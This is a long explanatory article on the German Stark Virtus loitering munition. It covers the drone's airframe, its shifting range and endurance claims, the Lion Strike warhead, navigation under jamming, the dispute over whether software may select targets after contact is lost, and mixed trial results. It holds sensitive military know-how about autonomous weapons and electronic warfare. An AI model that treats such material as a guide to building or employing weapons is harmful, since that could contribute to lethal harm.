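# The Stark Virtus loitering munition: design and claimed capabilities

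## What Virtus is, and its stated range and payload

Virtus is an electric attack drone made by the Berlin company Stark Defence. It takes off vertically, can circle while its operator looks for a target, and is destroyed when it dives into that target with its warhead. It is formally designated OWE-V, for One-Way Effector, Vertical; "effector" is the military term for the part of a system that does the damage. The Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces, signed a contract for it in February 2026. By mid-November it had successfully completed their live-warhead trials, according to CPM Defence Network's *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026), but its qualification (the formal proof that a weapon is safe, works and has the required effect) was still under way.

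The Bundeswehr classifies Virtus as a loitering munition, a type of weapon newspapers tend to call a kamikaze drone. It can stay over an area for some time, search it, and attack once the operator decides to. Valpolini (2026), in *TDW details its Lion Strike family of warheads aimed at loitering munitions*, points out that an anti-tank missile crew has a clear target before it fires and usually gets one shot, whereas a loitering munition crew knows the target area but perhaps not what kind of vehicle it will find there. The munition also attacks from above, which only a few missiles can do. Virtus is slower than a missile, cruising at roughly the speed of a car on a motorway.

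A loitering munition is itself the weapon, so each attack uses up the whole aircraft, including its motors, battery and camera, whereas a reusable drone returns after observing or releasing a weapon. The distinction is slightly less clear for Virtus, because it can also break off an attack and land.

Florian Seibel, who had already co-founded the German surveillance drone maker Quantum Systems, set up Stark in 2024. Sifted reports that the German government had asked him to arm Quantum Systems' drones, but he was unable to do so. The Next Web names Johannes Schaback as a co-founder of Stark. The company disclosed very little in its first year. Calibre Defence's *Details emerge of One Way Effector-Vertical (OWE-V), a loitering munition from STARK*, a translation of a February 2025 article from the German defence site Hartpunkt, mentions a Ukrainian news item from autumn 2024 about a Stark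 munition named SkyFall. The news item disappeared from the web shortly after it was published. Resilience Media's *Europe's Defence Renaissance Gets a VTOL Boost* (2025) covered Stark's public launch on 14 April 2025, with OWE-V as its first product. Resilience Media also reported that Seibel was still running Quantum Systems when Stark appointed the investor Uwe Horstmann as chief executive later that year.

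### Airframe and vertical take-off

The fullest public description of the aircraft predates the launch. Calibre Defence describes a picture from the deleted Ukrainian item, which showed four wings in the shape of an X, a propeller at the tip of each, and a tail with four short fins in the same arrangement. Several Israeli, Russian and German loitering munitions share the X layout, which is stable and allows a steep final approach. The same article puts the take-off weight of OWE-V at around 31 kg, including a 5 kg warhead that makes up about 16% of the total.

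The Virtus takes off vertically (VTOL), so its crew doesn't need catapults, launch tubes or pads, according to Stark's product page, *VIRTUS*. Stark presents this as an advantage for small groups of soldiers spread over a wide area, who can launch from wherever they are. However, a winged aircraft draws far more power when rising on its propellers than in level flight, when its wings carry the weight, and the climb drains the same battery that powers the rest of the flight.

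Stark claims that the Virtus can land vertically as well as take off vertically, which would let operators recover and reuse it. Army Recognition's *Stark Virtus German VTOL Kamikaze Drone Shaped by Battlefield Experience in Ukraine* (2025) describes a return-and-land function for flights on which the drone finds no target or an attack is not feasible. In its contract announcement, STARK (2026) wrote that the Bundeswehr could also use the same drones repeatedly in exercises.

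The training claim has some support from a user. Soldiers of the Danish Army's Intelligence Regiment learned to fly Virtus in November 2026. Nordic Defence Sector's *First Danish soldiers trained on STARK Virtus attack drone* (2026), which relays the Danish forces' own account, reports that most of the training involves no live warhead, so crews can land the drones and fly them again. This lowers the cost of training, and an army that had to destroy a munition in every practice flight would practise rarely. Landing with a live warhead after an abandoned attack is more delicate, and the public evidence for that capability is the maker's description.

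### The published figures

Stark's stated figures for the Virtus have changed several times in under two years. At the launch in April 2025, the company gave a range of 100 km, a flight time of one hour, a cruise speed of 120 km/h and a dive speed of up to 250 km/h. NextGen Defense reported the same figures and added that a crew could assemble and launch the drone in under five minutes. That September, a Stark representative at a trade fair gave a set-up time of two to ten minutes, according to Militarnyi's *German Company Stark Defence Presented Virtus Attack Drone, Already Operating at Front* (2025).

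By December 2025 the company claimed a range of more than 100 km and an endurance of more than an hour, according to the news agency dpa's *Successful test of German drone weapon "Virtus"* (2025). The larger increase came with the German contract two months later, when the figures rose to over 130 km and up to 90 minutes. The endurance figure has since fallen. In September 2026 the German broadcaster ntv's *Bundeswehr erhält bald Virtus-Kamikazedrohnen* (2026) gave a range of up to 130 km and an endurance of up to 75 minutes, and the product page listed the same figures in October.

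| Date | Source | Range | Endurance | Speed | Set-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (launch) | Army Recognition, NextGen Defense | 100 km | 60 min | cruise 120 km/h, dive 250 km/h | under 5 min |
| September 2025 | Militarnyi | up to 100 km | – | – | 2 to 10 min |
| December 2025 | dpa | over 100 km | over 60 min | – | – |
| February 2026 (contract) | STARK | over 130 km | up to 90 min | – | – |
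| 2026 (Nuremberg arms fair) | Valpolini | over 130 km | – | cruise over 120 km/h, dive over 250 km/h | – |
| September 2026 | ntv | up to 130 km | up to 75 min | – | – |
| October 2026 (product page) | STARK | 130 km | 75 min | dive 250 km/h | under 10 min |
| November 2026 (Danish forces) | Nordic Defence Sector | over 100 km | – | – | – |

Stark did not explain the rise in range or the later drop in endurance in either the announcement or the product page. A better battery, a lighter warhead or a more generous way of calculating it could account for the increased range. The 90 minutes might describe a flight without payload, or a version that never went into production, but this is guesswork. Both documents also omit the payload, wind and temperature that their figures assume, so readers cannot tell whether the aircraft changed or only the assumed conditions did.

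The stated set-up time, by contrast, got worse, doubling from under five minutes to under ten by May 2026. The increase may reflect experience with ordinary crews, or the count may start earlier, for example with the drone still in its box. The Danish forces' figure of "more than 100 km" is consistent with all the range figures in the table from December 2025 onward, and is the most cautious of the recent ones. It comes from a user rather than the seller, although nothing suggests that the Danes measured it themselves.

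### Distance against waiting time

Range and endurance are both maxima, and the drone cannot achieve both on one flight because time spent flying to an area reduces the time left to circle over it. At the 2025 cruise speed of 120 km/h, the drone covers 2 km a minute, so its circling time in minutes is roughly its endurance in minutes minus half the distance to the area in kilometres.

According to the launch figures, Virtus takes 50 of its 60 minutes to reach a target area 100 km away, leaving 10 minutes to search. It reaches an area 40 km away in 20 minutes, leaving 40. At the newer range of 130 km, the flight out takes 65 minutes, and the time left to search depends on which endurance figure is correct.

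| Distance to the area | Flight out at 120 km/h | Left of 60 min | Left of 75 min | Left of 90 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km | 20 min | 40 min | 55 min | 70 min |
| 100 km | 50 min | 10 min | 25 min | 40 min |
| 130 km | 65 min | out of reach | 10 min | 25 min |

On the October 2026 figures, Virtus can loiter for only 10 minutes at its maximum range, the same as when Stark introduced it. The extra 15 minutes of flight time are all used to cover the extra 30 km. At 100 km, however, its loitering time has risen from 10 minutes to 25, a real gain for a weapon whose selling point is that it can wait.

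This rough calculation leaves out the climb, the high power use at take-off and any battery reserve, all of which shorten the loiter time. Wind can matter more than any of them. Against a 30 km/h headwind, a drone with an airspeed of 120 km/h covers the ground at 90 km/h and needs about 67 minutes to fly 100 km, longer than the whole endurance claimed in 2025. Loiter time could also be longer than calculated, because a drone that circles slowly may use less power than one at cruise speed. Valpolini's "over 120 km/h" would shorten the flight out, though flying faster drains the battery sooner.

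Stark's stated ranges are shorter than speed multiplied by endurance would give. At 120 km/h, Virtus would cover 120 km in an hour and 180 km in 90 minutes, but the stated figures are 100 km and 130 km. The company may be allowing a reserve for the search and the attack, or the limit may come from something other than the battery, such as the range of the radio data link to the operator. Stark has published no explanation.

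These ranges are one-way distances. A drone that has to return can fly out only half as far, so even without loitering, Virtus could return from at most 60 km away on the launch figures, 75 km on the current ones and 90 km on those in the contract announcement. A crew therefore cannot use the full 130 km range and the return-and-land function on the same flight, and a Virtus sent to its maximum range will be lost even if it finds no target.

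Ten minutes over the target area may be plenty if another aircraft is already watching the target, but it is very little for a Virtus that has to find its own target at 130 km. Valpolini describes a reconnaissance drone, or a first loitering munition, finding the target area and calling in others to attack. Stark likewise offers Virtus for use alongside a reconnaissance drone, through its command and control software, Minerva.

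### The warhead and the Schrobenhausen test

Virtus can take different warheads. The one Stark has shown in public is the Lion Strike 110 from TDW, a German subsidiary of the missile maker MBDA. It is a shaped charge 110 millimetres in diameter, which pierces armour by turning a metal lining into a thin, very fast jet.

The warhead's weight does not match the payload figure. Fiorenza (2025), in *DSEI 2025*, gives 3 kg, and Valpolini gives slightly less, plus 100 to 300 grams for the safety and firing device. But the Danish forces put the current warhead at 5 kg, with the same armour penetration that TDW claims for the Lion Strike. The Danish figure may be the maximum payload, or it may include an optional fragmentation jacket and the mountings, but the published accounts don't explain the difference. If 3 kg is right, the warhead makes up about 10% of a 31 kg drone, rather than 16%.

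TDW and Stark signed a cooperation agreement in July 2025. In December they ran their own test of the Lion Strike warhead built into Virtus, firing it at a range in Schrobenhausen, Bavaria. Their joint statement of 22 December described the test as the first successful "hot strike" in Germany with the warhead built into the drone (STARK, 2025). Hartpunkt had reported flights with live warheads in Ukraine ten months earlier. The test was partly meant to measure penetration, and dpa reported that the warhead penetrated more than 800 mm of armour steel, "according to the company".

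That number has since appeared in three forms. In December it was "more than 800 mm", which is a minimum. Valpolini gives 800 mm of rolled homogeneous armour, the steel that engineers use as a standard for comparison. The Danish forces wrote "up to 800 mm", which is a maximum. The difference may not matter much for an attack from above, since tanks have far thinner steel on the roof than at the front.

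Reactive armour is harder to defeat because it has explosive blocks on the outside of the tank that go off when hit and break up the jet. Army Recognition's *Germany's TDW and STARK validate LION STRIKE 110 warhead in live-fire test* (2025) reports, based on TDW's LinkedIn posts, that the firing confirmed the warhead's effect against such armour. In their joint statement, the companies say only that the system "will be usable against reactive armour in the future". Accounts of the warhead's design also differ. Militarnyi's *German Companies TDW and STARK Successfully Test LION STRIKE 110 Warhead* describes tandem charges, in which a small charge goes off ahead of the main one to clear the reactive block. Valpolini, who spoke to TDW at the Nuremberg fair, describes a single charge, with a tandem version available if a customer asks for it. His account fits the joint statement, and together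 they make it unlikely that the December firing showed Virtus defeating reactive armour.

The warhead was not finished either. TDW told Fiorenza in September 2025 that the Lion Strike had reached the top of the scale engineers use to rate technical maturity, but at the Nuremberg fair in 2026 its representatives said final qualification would take another two months.

The December firing tested the warhead and whether the warhead, fuze and drone work together, but not the drone's accuracy. The joint statement does not include the number of shots, the distance flown, the hit rate or whether any targets were moving. The 800 mm figure applies when Virtus strikes a tank squarely, and how often it would do so depends on its navigation and guidance.

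## Navigation, targeting and resistance to jamming

To hit a tank, Virtus has to reach the right area, distinguish the tank from its surroundings and keep it in view throughout the descent. Software does most of this, but the operator gives instructions before the flight and makes one decision near the end. Published accounts don't make clear what happens if jamming cuts the operator off before that decision.

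### One flight, from route to dive

According to Forces News' *X marks the spot as Ukrainians keep Russian armour at a distance*, the operator first plots a route of waypoints on a map and enters what the drone should look for. After take-off, the software tracks the drone's position and flies it along the route while the operator supervises.

A Stark representative told Militarnyi in September 2025 that once Virtus reaches the search area, the camera in its nose films the ground and machine-learning algorithms pick out likely targets. According to dpa, the intended targets are main battle tanks, air-defence missile positions and radar sites. Such software compares the camera picture with patterns it has learned from example images. It may recognise a tank without being able to tell whose it is, which matters in Ukraine, where both armies use tanks of Soviet design. It can also mistake wrecks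 and dummies for real targets. The representative said that Stark still planned to modernise the sensor unit and expand the AI libraries to make recognition more accurate.

When a likely target appears, the operator orders the attack or aborts it. Forces News describes a drone that spots the target itself. SPARTANAT's *Test of an AI-powered drone network* (2026), an account of Bundeswehr trials, describes a munition that circles until it receives a target over the data link. The operator sees the target on a display and can then send the munition against it. In both accounts a person judges the target from a screen, but neither describes how good the picture is or how long the operator has to decide.

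During the dive, software keeps the target in the camera's view and steers the drone towards it. At the stated dive speed of 250 km/h, the drone covers about 70 metres a second, which leaves an operator little time for corrections. The operator can call off the dive only while the data link works.

### Navigation without satellites

Electronic warfare can cut a drone off from satellite navigation (GNSS, such as GPS and Galileo), which it uses to find its position, or from the data link, which carries pictures to the operator and commands back. A drone can lose one and keep the other, and the two losses have largely different remedies.

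STARK replaces satellite navigation with a combination of visual odometry, satellite imagery and known landmarks. Visual odometry estimates the drone's movement from the change between successive camera images. If a crossroads moves down the picture between two frames, the software can use the size of that shift, the drone's height and the camera's angle to calculate how far the drone has flown.

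Each of these estimates starts from the previous one, so small errors stay in the total and build up with distance. An estimate that is wrong by 1% of the distance flown is wrong by a kilometre after 100 km. A heading error of one degree over the same distance puts the drone about 1.75 km to the side. (These numbers illustrate the principle and are not figures for Virtus.)

A map match corrects the drift because the stored satellite image has known coordinates. If the software matches a river bend or a road junction to the image, it gets a position that doesn't depend on earlier estimates, so only the error in the match itself remains. Drift then builds up again from the new position. With the same 1% error and a good match every 5 km, drift would add only about 50 metres between matches. A false match can do more harm than no match, because the software then resets the drone's estimated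 position to the wrong place.

Camera navigation is harder at night, when an ordinary camera picks up little and a thermal camera records warmth, which doesn't look much like a daylight satellite photograph. Low cloud can hide the ground completely. Water, fresh snow and large uniform fields have few features to match with the satellite photograph or to track from one frame to the next. Harvests, floods and shelling also change the ground after the satellite has photographed it. These limits apply to camera navigation in general, and Stark may have dealt with some of them. Nordic Defence Sector reports that the Danish forces credit Virtus with sensors that identify targets by day and at night, but spotting a warm engine in the dark is a different task from working out the munition's own position.

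Stark's product page claims precise navigation without satellites but gives no error in metres and no test conditions such as light, weather, terrain or distance flown. The Danish forces also say Virtus can navigate by the terrain when jamming blocks satellite navigation, but Nordic Defence Sector reports no measurements from them. The Bundeswehr may eventually have measurements, because BMVg's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the German defence ministry's concept for artificial intelligence, requires accuracy, reliability and error rates to be monitored for AI systems in use. It is unclear whether the ministry would publish such figures for a weapon.

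### Keeping the data link, or doing without it

Stark's first protection for the data link is to use several channels, so that if jamming blocks one, another may still get through. Its product page advertises "multiple layers" of communications technology, and its representative told Militarnyi that the channels are adapted to electronic warfare. Stark doesn't specify the channels, presumably because the details would help an enemy.

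Distance can break the link even without jamming. The radio signals that carry video travel in nearly straight lines, while the earth curves away beneath them. Over flat ground, a drone 100 km away has to fly at about 600 metres to stay within line of sight of an antenna at ground level, and a drone 130 km away has to fly at about 1,000 metres. If it dives from those heights, it drops below the horizon and loses the link unless another aircraft or a satellite relays the signal.

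Virtus therefore needs to be able to finish an attack on its own. Stark's second protection is onboard terminal guidance, which steers the final approach. Sources cited by Calibre Defence in February 2025 said that AI support keeps the drone from losing its target in this phase even if the connection fails.

Reported problems with a rival drone, the HX-2 made by the German company Helsing, are a reason for caution about such descriptions. In February 2026 Tobias Pflüger wrote about both of the Bundeswehr's planned loitering munitions for the Informationsstelle Militarisierung, a German research group critical of the armed forces. He quotes a Bloomberg report that jamming near the front in Ukraine cut the HX-2's connection to its operators, and that the drones lacked AI components that should have let them fly without a pilot. Helsing replied that the first documented hit rates were encouraging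 and that it was too early to draw conclusions. This is not evidence about Virtus, but a drone at the front may lack some of the software its maker describes. Stark told Militarnyi in September 2025 that it still planned to improve protection against electronic warfare.

### Minerva and the "swarm"

Operators use Minerva software to plan missions and control several drones at once. Stark's *AGENTIC C2 SOFTWARE FOR MULTI-DOMAIN OPERATIONS* claims that Minerva merges data from different sensors, including radio receivers that pick up enemy transmissions, and shortens the time between finding a target and attacking it. "Agentic" is the industry's word for software that can plan and carry out a series of steps with little supervision, and "C2" stands for command and control. Stark writes that operators "define mission behavior" and that Minerva keeps the mission going without satellite navigation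 and under jamming. The company doesn't specify whether that means flying the planned route to its end or carrying out an attack.

Stark also advertises Virtus for use in swarms. *Centralized Control Architecture for Human-Supervised Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms* defines a swarm as any coordinated group of three or more unmanned platforms under one command with a shared objective. Under this definition, the platforms need not coordinate among themselves, and a person could choose every target.

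The trials that Stark calls swarms appear to be shared tasking, in which one aircraft finds the target, software passes it on and another aircraft attacks. In a press release on a Bundeswehr exercise, Stark describes a Vector reconnaissance drone from Quantum Systems working with Minerva and Virtus to reduce the time between detection and engagement. SPARTANAT describes the same kind of arrangement at the Ohrdruf training area and calls it a drone network. Militarnyi's *Tested in Ukraine*, which relies on a post by Quantum Systems, reports that a Vector also found a target in Ukraine and relayed its coordinates for a Virtus strike.

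Drones can cooperate in this way while a person approves each target as the software passes it on. Stark doesn't say in its press release who selected and approved the targets, so it's unclear whether the drones chose them. It's also unclear how much of the coordination Minerva did. According to SPARTANAT, a central element of the German trials was C2-UMS, a program the Bundeswehr developed to combine different types of drone into one system. Minerva may have controlled Stark's drones under C2-UMS, but neither Stark nor SPARTANAT explains which tasks each program handled.

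The Danish forces describe swarm attacks as a new capability for their army. Nordic Defence Sector's report doesn't include the number of drones in such an attack or the decisions they would make as a group.

### What happens when contact is lost

A seller could use "resistance to jamming" to describe two different capabilities. In the first case, the link fails after an operator has seen a tank on the screen and ordered the attack, and Virtus would still hit that tank. A person would have chosen the target, and the software would have completed the attack. In the second case, the link fails before anyone has seen a target, and Virtus would continue to search, find a tank and attack it. The software would then have chosen the tank, and the operator would have chosen at most the area and the type of target.

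The published texts support different readings:

| Source | The operator's part | After loss of the link | Reading it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibre Defence, February 2025 | – | Guidance keeps hold of the target in the final approach | Finishing an attack already under way |
| Militarnyi, September 2025 | Has "the option of manual confirmation" before impact | – | Unclear whether confirmation is compulsory |
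| Forces News, undated | Orders the attack or aborts | – | Operator decides |
| SPARTANAT, April 2026 | Sees the assigned target and can order the attack | System can "subsequently operate autonomously" | Finishing an approved attack |
| CPM Defence Network, November 2026 | Decides before the system engages | – | Operator decides |
| Nordic Defence Sector, November 2026 | – | Drone can detect and lock onto military targets on its own | Selecting a target after contact is lost |

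In SPARTANAT's account, the munition receives its target over the data link, the operator may then send it to attack, and only after that can the system work by itself. A drone that loses contact before this point has no target to attack. The text in CPM Defence Network, which came from the press office of the Bundeswehr's procurement branch, fits this reading, although it doesn't cover jamming.

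The Danish forces made a different claim on 26 November 2026. According to Nordic Defence Sector, they said Virtus can detect military targets and lock onto them on its own if jamming cuts the link to the operator. This suggests that the software selects the target, since a drone that still has to detect its target presumably hasn't been given one. The reported claim doesn't include an attack, however. Locking on means that the software fixes on an object and follows it, and the drone could then wait for the link to return, or break off and fly home. The article's summary says the drone can "autonomously identify and strike targets even when jammed", but the article's text doesn't support the word "strike".

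Nordic Defence Sector paraphrases the Danish sentence in English, so it is risky to infer much from the verb "detect". The original could mean that Virtus finds an approved target again after losing sight of it, for instance when a tank passes behind trees.

The German and Danish accounts could both be right, because the Germans describe how a crew uses the weapon and the Danes describe what it can do. The same software might be able to select a target after losing contact, with each army deciding whether to allow it, but no published account confirms that Virtus has such a setting. Teige (2026), in *Denmark Adds Long-Range Attack Drones*, reports that the Danish army calls Virtus semi-autonomous but did not explain in its announcement how it will govern the autonomous functions.

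### The dispute over human control

Stark doesn't state on its Virtus or Minerva pages whether a person must approve every attack. Its closest public statement is the representative's remark that the operator has the option of confirming. This suggests that confirmation isn't required, but the representative may have been speaking loosely at a trade fair.

In answers to questions from the AfD parliamentary group, the German government distinguishes weapons with autonomous functions under human control from fully autonomous weapons beyond human control (Deutscher Bundestag, *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie*, 2026). It rejects fully autonomous weapons and seeks an international ban on them, and it wants international rules for weapons with autonomous functions.

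Which side of this line Virtus falls on depends on what counts as control, for which BMVg lists several conditions. People must have suitable training, understand how the weapon works, set its rules of use and fix the mission's objective, target types, duration and area. They must also test the weapon, review its legality and bear responsibility for its use within a chain of command. The list, which the ministry presents as incomplete, does not include approval of each individual target. An operator who sends Virtus to look for tanks in a defined area for ten minutes might therefore satisfy these conditions even if the link failed and the software selected the tank.

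The ministry also defines lethal autonomous weapons narrowly, as weapons that are intended primarily to use lethal force against people alone, that perceive, decide and act without any human influence, and that learn from the results. A drone built to destroy tanks falls outside this definition even if it loses its data link, although its strikes can kill the crews.

One of the main moral objections covers those crews, even though an enemy may lawfully kill them. A publication of the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a political foundation close to Germany's Christian Democrats, sets out the argument that delegating life-and-death decisions to algorithms violates human dignity, except in self-defence, and that automated killing on a broad scale turns people into objects. The objection has little force against a Virtus that finishes an attack a person has ordered, but it applies directly to one that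 chooses a tank after losing contact.

Armies already use munitions that pick their own targets, a precedent that a defender of Virtus could cite. Germany's SMArt 155 artillery shell, for example, releases two submunitions that search the ground below for armoured vehicles and fire at what they find, with no further decision by the gunner. But those submunitions search a small area for seconds, shortly after a person has chosen where to fire. Virtus could search for many minutes, and civilians or friendly troops may move into the area in that time.

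Shortly before the parliamentary committees were due to vote on 25 February 2026, Pflüger objected that the Bundeswehr was to receive the drones without the ethical criteria for use that had been central to the armed-drone debate of 2020 and 2021. He wrote that the public was arguing about whether the weapons worked and hardly discussing whether Germany should have them. He doesn't discuss what the drones do after losing contact.

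The ministry's AI concept partly answers Pflüger. It has a section on ethics as well as the conditions for human control, but it took effect on 9 April, six weeks after the planned vote, and it covers AI across the whole ministry rather than this type of weapon. The government also told the AfD group that parliament sets the framework for armed missions through the mandates it approves. When the group asked who would be responsible if a software error led an autonomous system to attack civilians, the government replied only that it could assess such a case individually, so Pflüger's point about missing criteria still largely holds.

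Stark designed Virtus to land after an abandoned attack, though the drone can't do so from its maximum range. *Why does my rambling from yesterday bother me?* (2026), by the German civil liberties group Aktion Freiheit statt Angst, quotes Pflüger and overreaches by adding that these drones "must kill" because they are not supposed to return. Germany's constitution allows the country to use its forces only for defence, but that rule concerns the purpose of a deployment, and a defending army can use an anti-tank drone against an invader. The group therefore also overreaches when it calls the drones purely offensive weapons that conflict with the rule.

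Software updates complicate any assurance about human control. Stark advertises that it can retrain and redeploy its AI within hours, using battlefield data. The ministry requires AI systems to be checked again for conformity with law and ethical standards after every substantial change. An update that altered what Virtus does after losing contact would surely count as substantial, but it's less clear whether one that taught the software to recognise another type of vehicle would.

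## Tests and combat use, 2025 to 2026

Virtus has flown against practice targets in Ukraine, Kenya and Germany. It has also flown against a Russian target, according to the maker of the reconnaissance drone that worked with it. Published accounts give the number of launches for only two trials, both in October 2025, and Virtus missed on every launch in both. Later trials reportedly went much better, but the Bundeswehr has given few figures for them.

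### Ukraine, summer 2025

In July 2025 Militarnyi reported that Virtus had hit a training target in Ukraine from 40 km away, using a relay. The relay presumably kept the drone in contact with an operator, so the hit is not evidence that Virtus can finish an attack without one. Militarnyi's later summary of the test leaves out who ran it, the type of target and the number of attempts.

The first reported combat strike was in the Zaporizhzhia region, where Ukrainian forces used a Vector to find the target for Virtus. Quantum Systems released a video of the strike on 23 August. Litnarovych's *Ukraine Unleashes German Cutting-Edge Virtus Drone, Hitting Russian Target in Debut Strike* calls it the first confirmed battlefield use of Virtus, but the confirmation comes from Quantum Systems, which shares a founder with Stark. Table.Media's *Drone manufacturer Quantum Systems and Stark present new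 defense system* (2025) is more careful and reports the success as the two companies' claim.

The video makes it likely that Virtus hit something. The accounts don't identify the target, describe the damage or mention how many drones the Ukrainians launched. A company can also choose which strikes to publicize.

### Kenya and Munster, October 2025

In October 2025, Stark brought four drones to Haraka Storm, an annual British Army exercise in Kenya. It launched two, and both missed "considerably", according to a person quoted in Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a 'feature, not a bug' for Stark*. Harici's *A disaster for Stark* (2025), which retells a Financial Times report, adds that the drones carried no warheads and were supposed to fly into their targets to simulate an attack. Stark was willing to crash only two of them and did not let soldiers operate them. The Jerusalem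 Post repeats insiders' claim, first published by the German newspaper Handelsblatt, that Stark left the range early because the tests were going badly.

Helsing also took part, and Harici reports five successful attacks by its HX-2. According to Defence Blog's *British Army trials new recon-strike drones in Kenya*, which relies on an update from a Helsing employee, British soldiers flew the HX-2 themselves over 18 days without direct support from Helsing. Resilience Media describes 35-degree heat and torrential rain, but the HX-2 flew in the same exercise, so the weather explains the misses only if it affected Virtus more.

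The Bundeswehr held its own trial near Munster, in Lower Saxony, in the same month. Virtus made two attacks in front of soldiers and industry representatives, and both failed. One drone went out of control and crashed into woodland. DroneXL's *Germany Awards $950M Drone Contract Despite Disastrous Test Results* reports that it had missed its target by more than 150 metres. Pflüger's article for IMI, the research group critical of the armed forces, quotes the Süddeutsche Zeitung's report that the drones flew without live munitions and that the trial was meant to check accuracy, assess the software and instruct future operators.

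Kohanets and Frolova report in *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate* that the HX-2 hit 17 times in 17 launches at Munster, Germany. Rheinmetall, the third company in line for a contract, reportedly did not take part. The Jerusalem Post reverses the figures, with 17 hits in Kenya and five in Germany. Harici agrees with Kohanets and Frolova that the 17 hits were in Germany, which makes their version more likely, although all these accounts draw on a small number of leaks.

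Some of the people covering the trials had connections to the companies. Pflüger, again citing the Süddeutsche Zeitung, notes that the tabloid Bild covered the trial in a way that was very favourable to Helsing, and that a former editor-in-chief of Bild had become Helsing's head of communications that August. Stark said the leak had not come from its side. None of this casts much doubt on the misses, which Stark's published replies don't deny.

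Accounts of a battery fire conflict. DroneXL and The Jerusalem Post report that one drone's battery ignited on impact, whereas Resilience Media reports that it apparently burst into flames in mid-air. Harici first describes a fire on impact and later a drone that fell to the ground burning. Only The Jerusalem Post also describes a battery fire in the German trial. The timing matters because a crash can easily set fire to a damaged battery, whereas a fire in flight would be a fault that might have caused the miss.

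### The argument over the failures

According to Harici, Stark replied, "We have crashed not once or twice, but hundreds of times," describing this as how it tests and develops weapons. In Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials*, a spokesperson said that the exercises were experimental and that Stark had successfully flown more than a dozen missions in Kenya. That is compatible with two failed attacks, since a drone can complete a flight without attacking anything.

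The spokesperson also said that the system in Ukraine worked differently, with one drone finding the target and another striking it, and that Stark was still adapting the German and British versions. This may help explain the October misses, but it also makes the Ukrainian strike weaker evidence for the version the Bundeswehr was considering.

Several people outside the company defended Stark. A source in the British defence ministry told Resilience Media that it was refreshing to see real range tests instead of hard-to-verify claims of success. Samuel Burrell of the investment fund Expeditions, which has no stake in Stark, argued that a company that never fails is moving too slowly. John Ridge of the NATO Innovation Fund, which does have a stake, called failures "a feature of innovation" and said that learning from them is what counts for a start-up.

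Nicholas Nelson, a partner at the investment firm Archangel, thought people should be much less forgiving of poor performance in defence than in other industries. Resilience Media's Ukrainian military contacts said soldiers can die if a new weapon works less well than the one it replaces. A person familiar with the German trial told the Financial Times that Stark had "oversold" its capabilities.

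The objection that Stark oversold Virtus is harder to answer. Shortly before the trials, Horstmann told ntv that Stark was hearing that Virtus was among the top performers, and he told the Financial Times that the company would be ready to build thousands from January 2026. Crashing prototypes is a reasonable way to develop a drone, but it doesn't excuse describing Virtus as nearly ready for mass production.

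### Altmark and Ohrdruf

In early December 2025 the Bundeswehr Planning Office tested loitering munitions from several manufacturers at the Altmark training area, networked with reconnaissance drones and command software. More than ten companies took part, according to SPARTANAT's *Testing drone swarms* (2025). Kohanets and Frolova report that Bundeswehr video showed munitions attacking a truck-sized target, and an official statement credited every participating manufacturer with direct hits, which could mean as few as one each.

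General Carsten Breuer, the Bundeswehr's highest-ranking soldier, then put the hit probability of Virtus and the HX-2 in recent tests at more than 90% and considered this good enough to begin procurement. Kohanets and Frolova take the figure from the Ukrainian site Defence Express, which thought that Breuer's remarks and the footage of a successful Virtus strike were meant to counter talk of a 30% success rate for some of the systems. The published accounts don't include the number of shots, the distances or the jamming conditions. It is also unclear from them whether Breuer meant only the Altmark tests and whether each drone had passed 90% separately.

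The Planning Office ran more complex scenarios at the Ohrdruf training area in April 2026. SPARTANAT reported that the network successfully engaged both fixed and moving targets, but again published no hit numbers. Moving targets are a harder test of terminal guidance because the software must track the vehicle while steering the drone. However, the network included several munitions, so the result doesn't establish that Virtus hit a moving target.

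STARK, which took part, concluded that the systems perform reliably in battlefield conditions, but did not say whether those conditions included jamming. Defence Blog's *Bundeswehr tests AI drone swarms with STARK loitering munitions* suggests that linking the drones in this way can cut the time between detection and attack from minutes to seconds, but cites no timing from the exercise.

### Live warheads, August to November 2026

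On 19 November 2026 the Bundeswehr's procurement office announced that Virtus and the HX-2 had successfully completed firings with live warheads. The statement, quoted in *Bundeswehr startet Ausbildung an Kamikaze-Drohnen noch in diesem Jahr* (Wiegold, 2026), dates the tests to calendar week 46 (9 to 15 November). *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (Höller, 2026) also places both drones' trials in November.

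The November date is probably wrong for Virtus. According to hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr schließt Hot-Strike-Testkampagne mit Loitering Munition Virtus und HX-2 erfolgreich ab* (2026), Virtus finished its live firings at the end of August, and only the HX-2 flew in November. Hartpunkt's *Loitering Munition* (2026) had already reported on 8 September that a first campaign was complete. The procurement office seems to have combined two campaigns in one announcement.

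Much of the testing took place at Meppen, the Bundeswehr's technical centre for weapons and ammunition. The drones had to hit specified targets reliably, and their warheads had to detonate properly and have the intended effect. Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026) describes the targets as hard targets, and a Bundeswehr photograph published by CPM Defence Network shows Virtus flying low towards a Leopard 1, an old German battle tank. The trials are better evidence than the warhead firing at Schrobenhausen that Stark (2025) announced, because the buyer ran them and they tested accuracy. But the procurement office did not publish the number of launches or hits, or define "reliably".

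Overall qualification was still under way at the time of the announcement, although hartpunkt's *Loitering Munition Systeme mittlerer Reichweite* (2026) had described the formal proof as nearly complete on 2 October. Wiegold explains that neither drone is fully developed and that the defence ministry buys, tests and trains in parallel to save time. Soldiers may therefore receive a different version from the one flown at Meppen.

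### What the hit counts can show

A dash in the table marks a detail that the published accounts leave out.

| Event | Run by | Target | Virtus launches | Reported result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, by July 2025 | – | Training target at 40 km | – | One hit | Militarnyi |
| Zaporizhzhia region, by 23 August 2025 | Ukrainian forces | Russian target, type not given | – | One hit | Quantum Systems, relayed by Militarnyi |
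| Kenya, October 2025 | British Army | – | 2 | Two misses | Resilience Media, Harici |
| Munster, October 2025 | Bundeswehr | – | 2 | Two misses | Harici |
| Altmark, December 2025 | Bundeswehr Planning Office | Truck-sized | – | Direct hits; Breuer's figure of over 90% for recent tests | Kohanets and Frolova |
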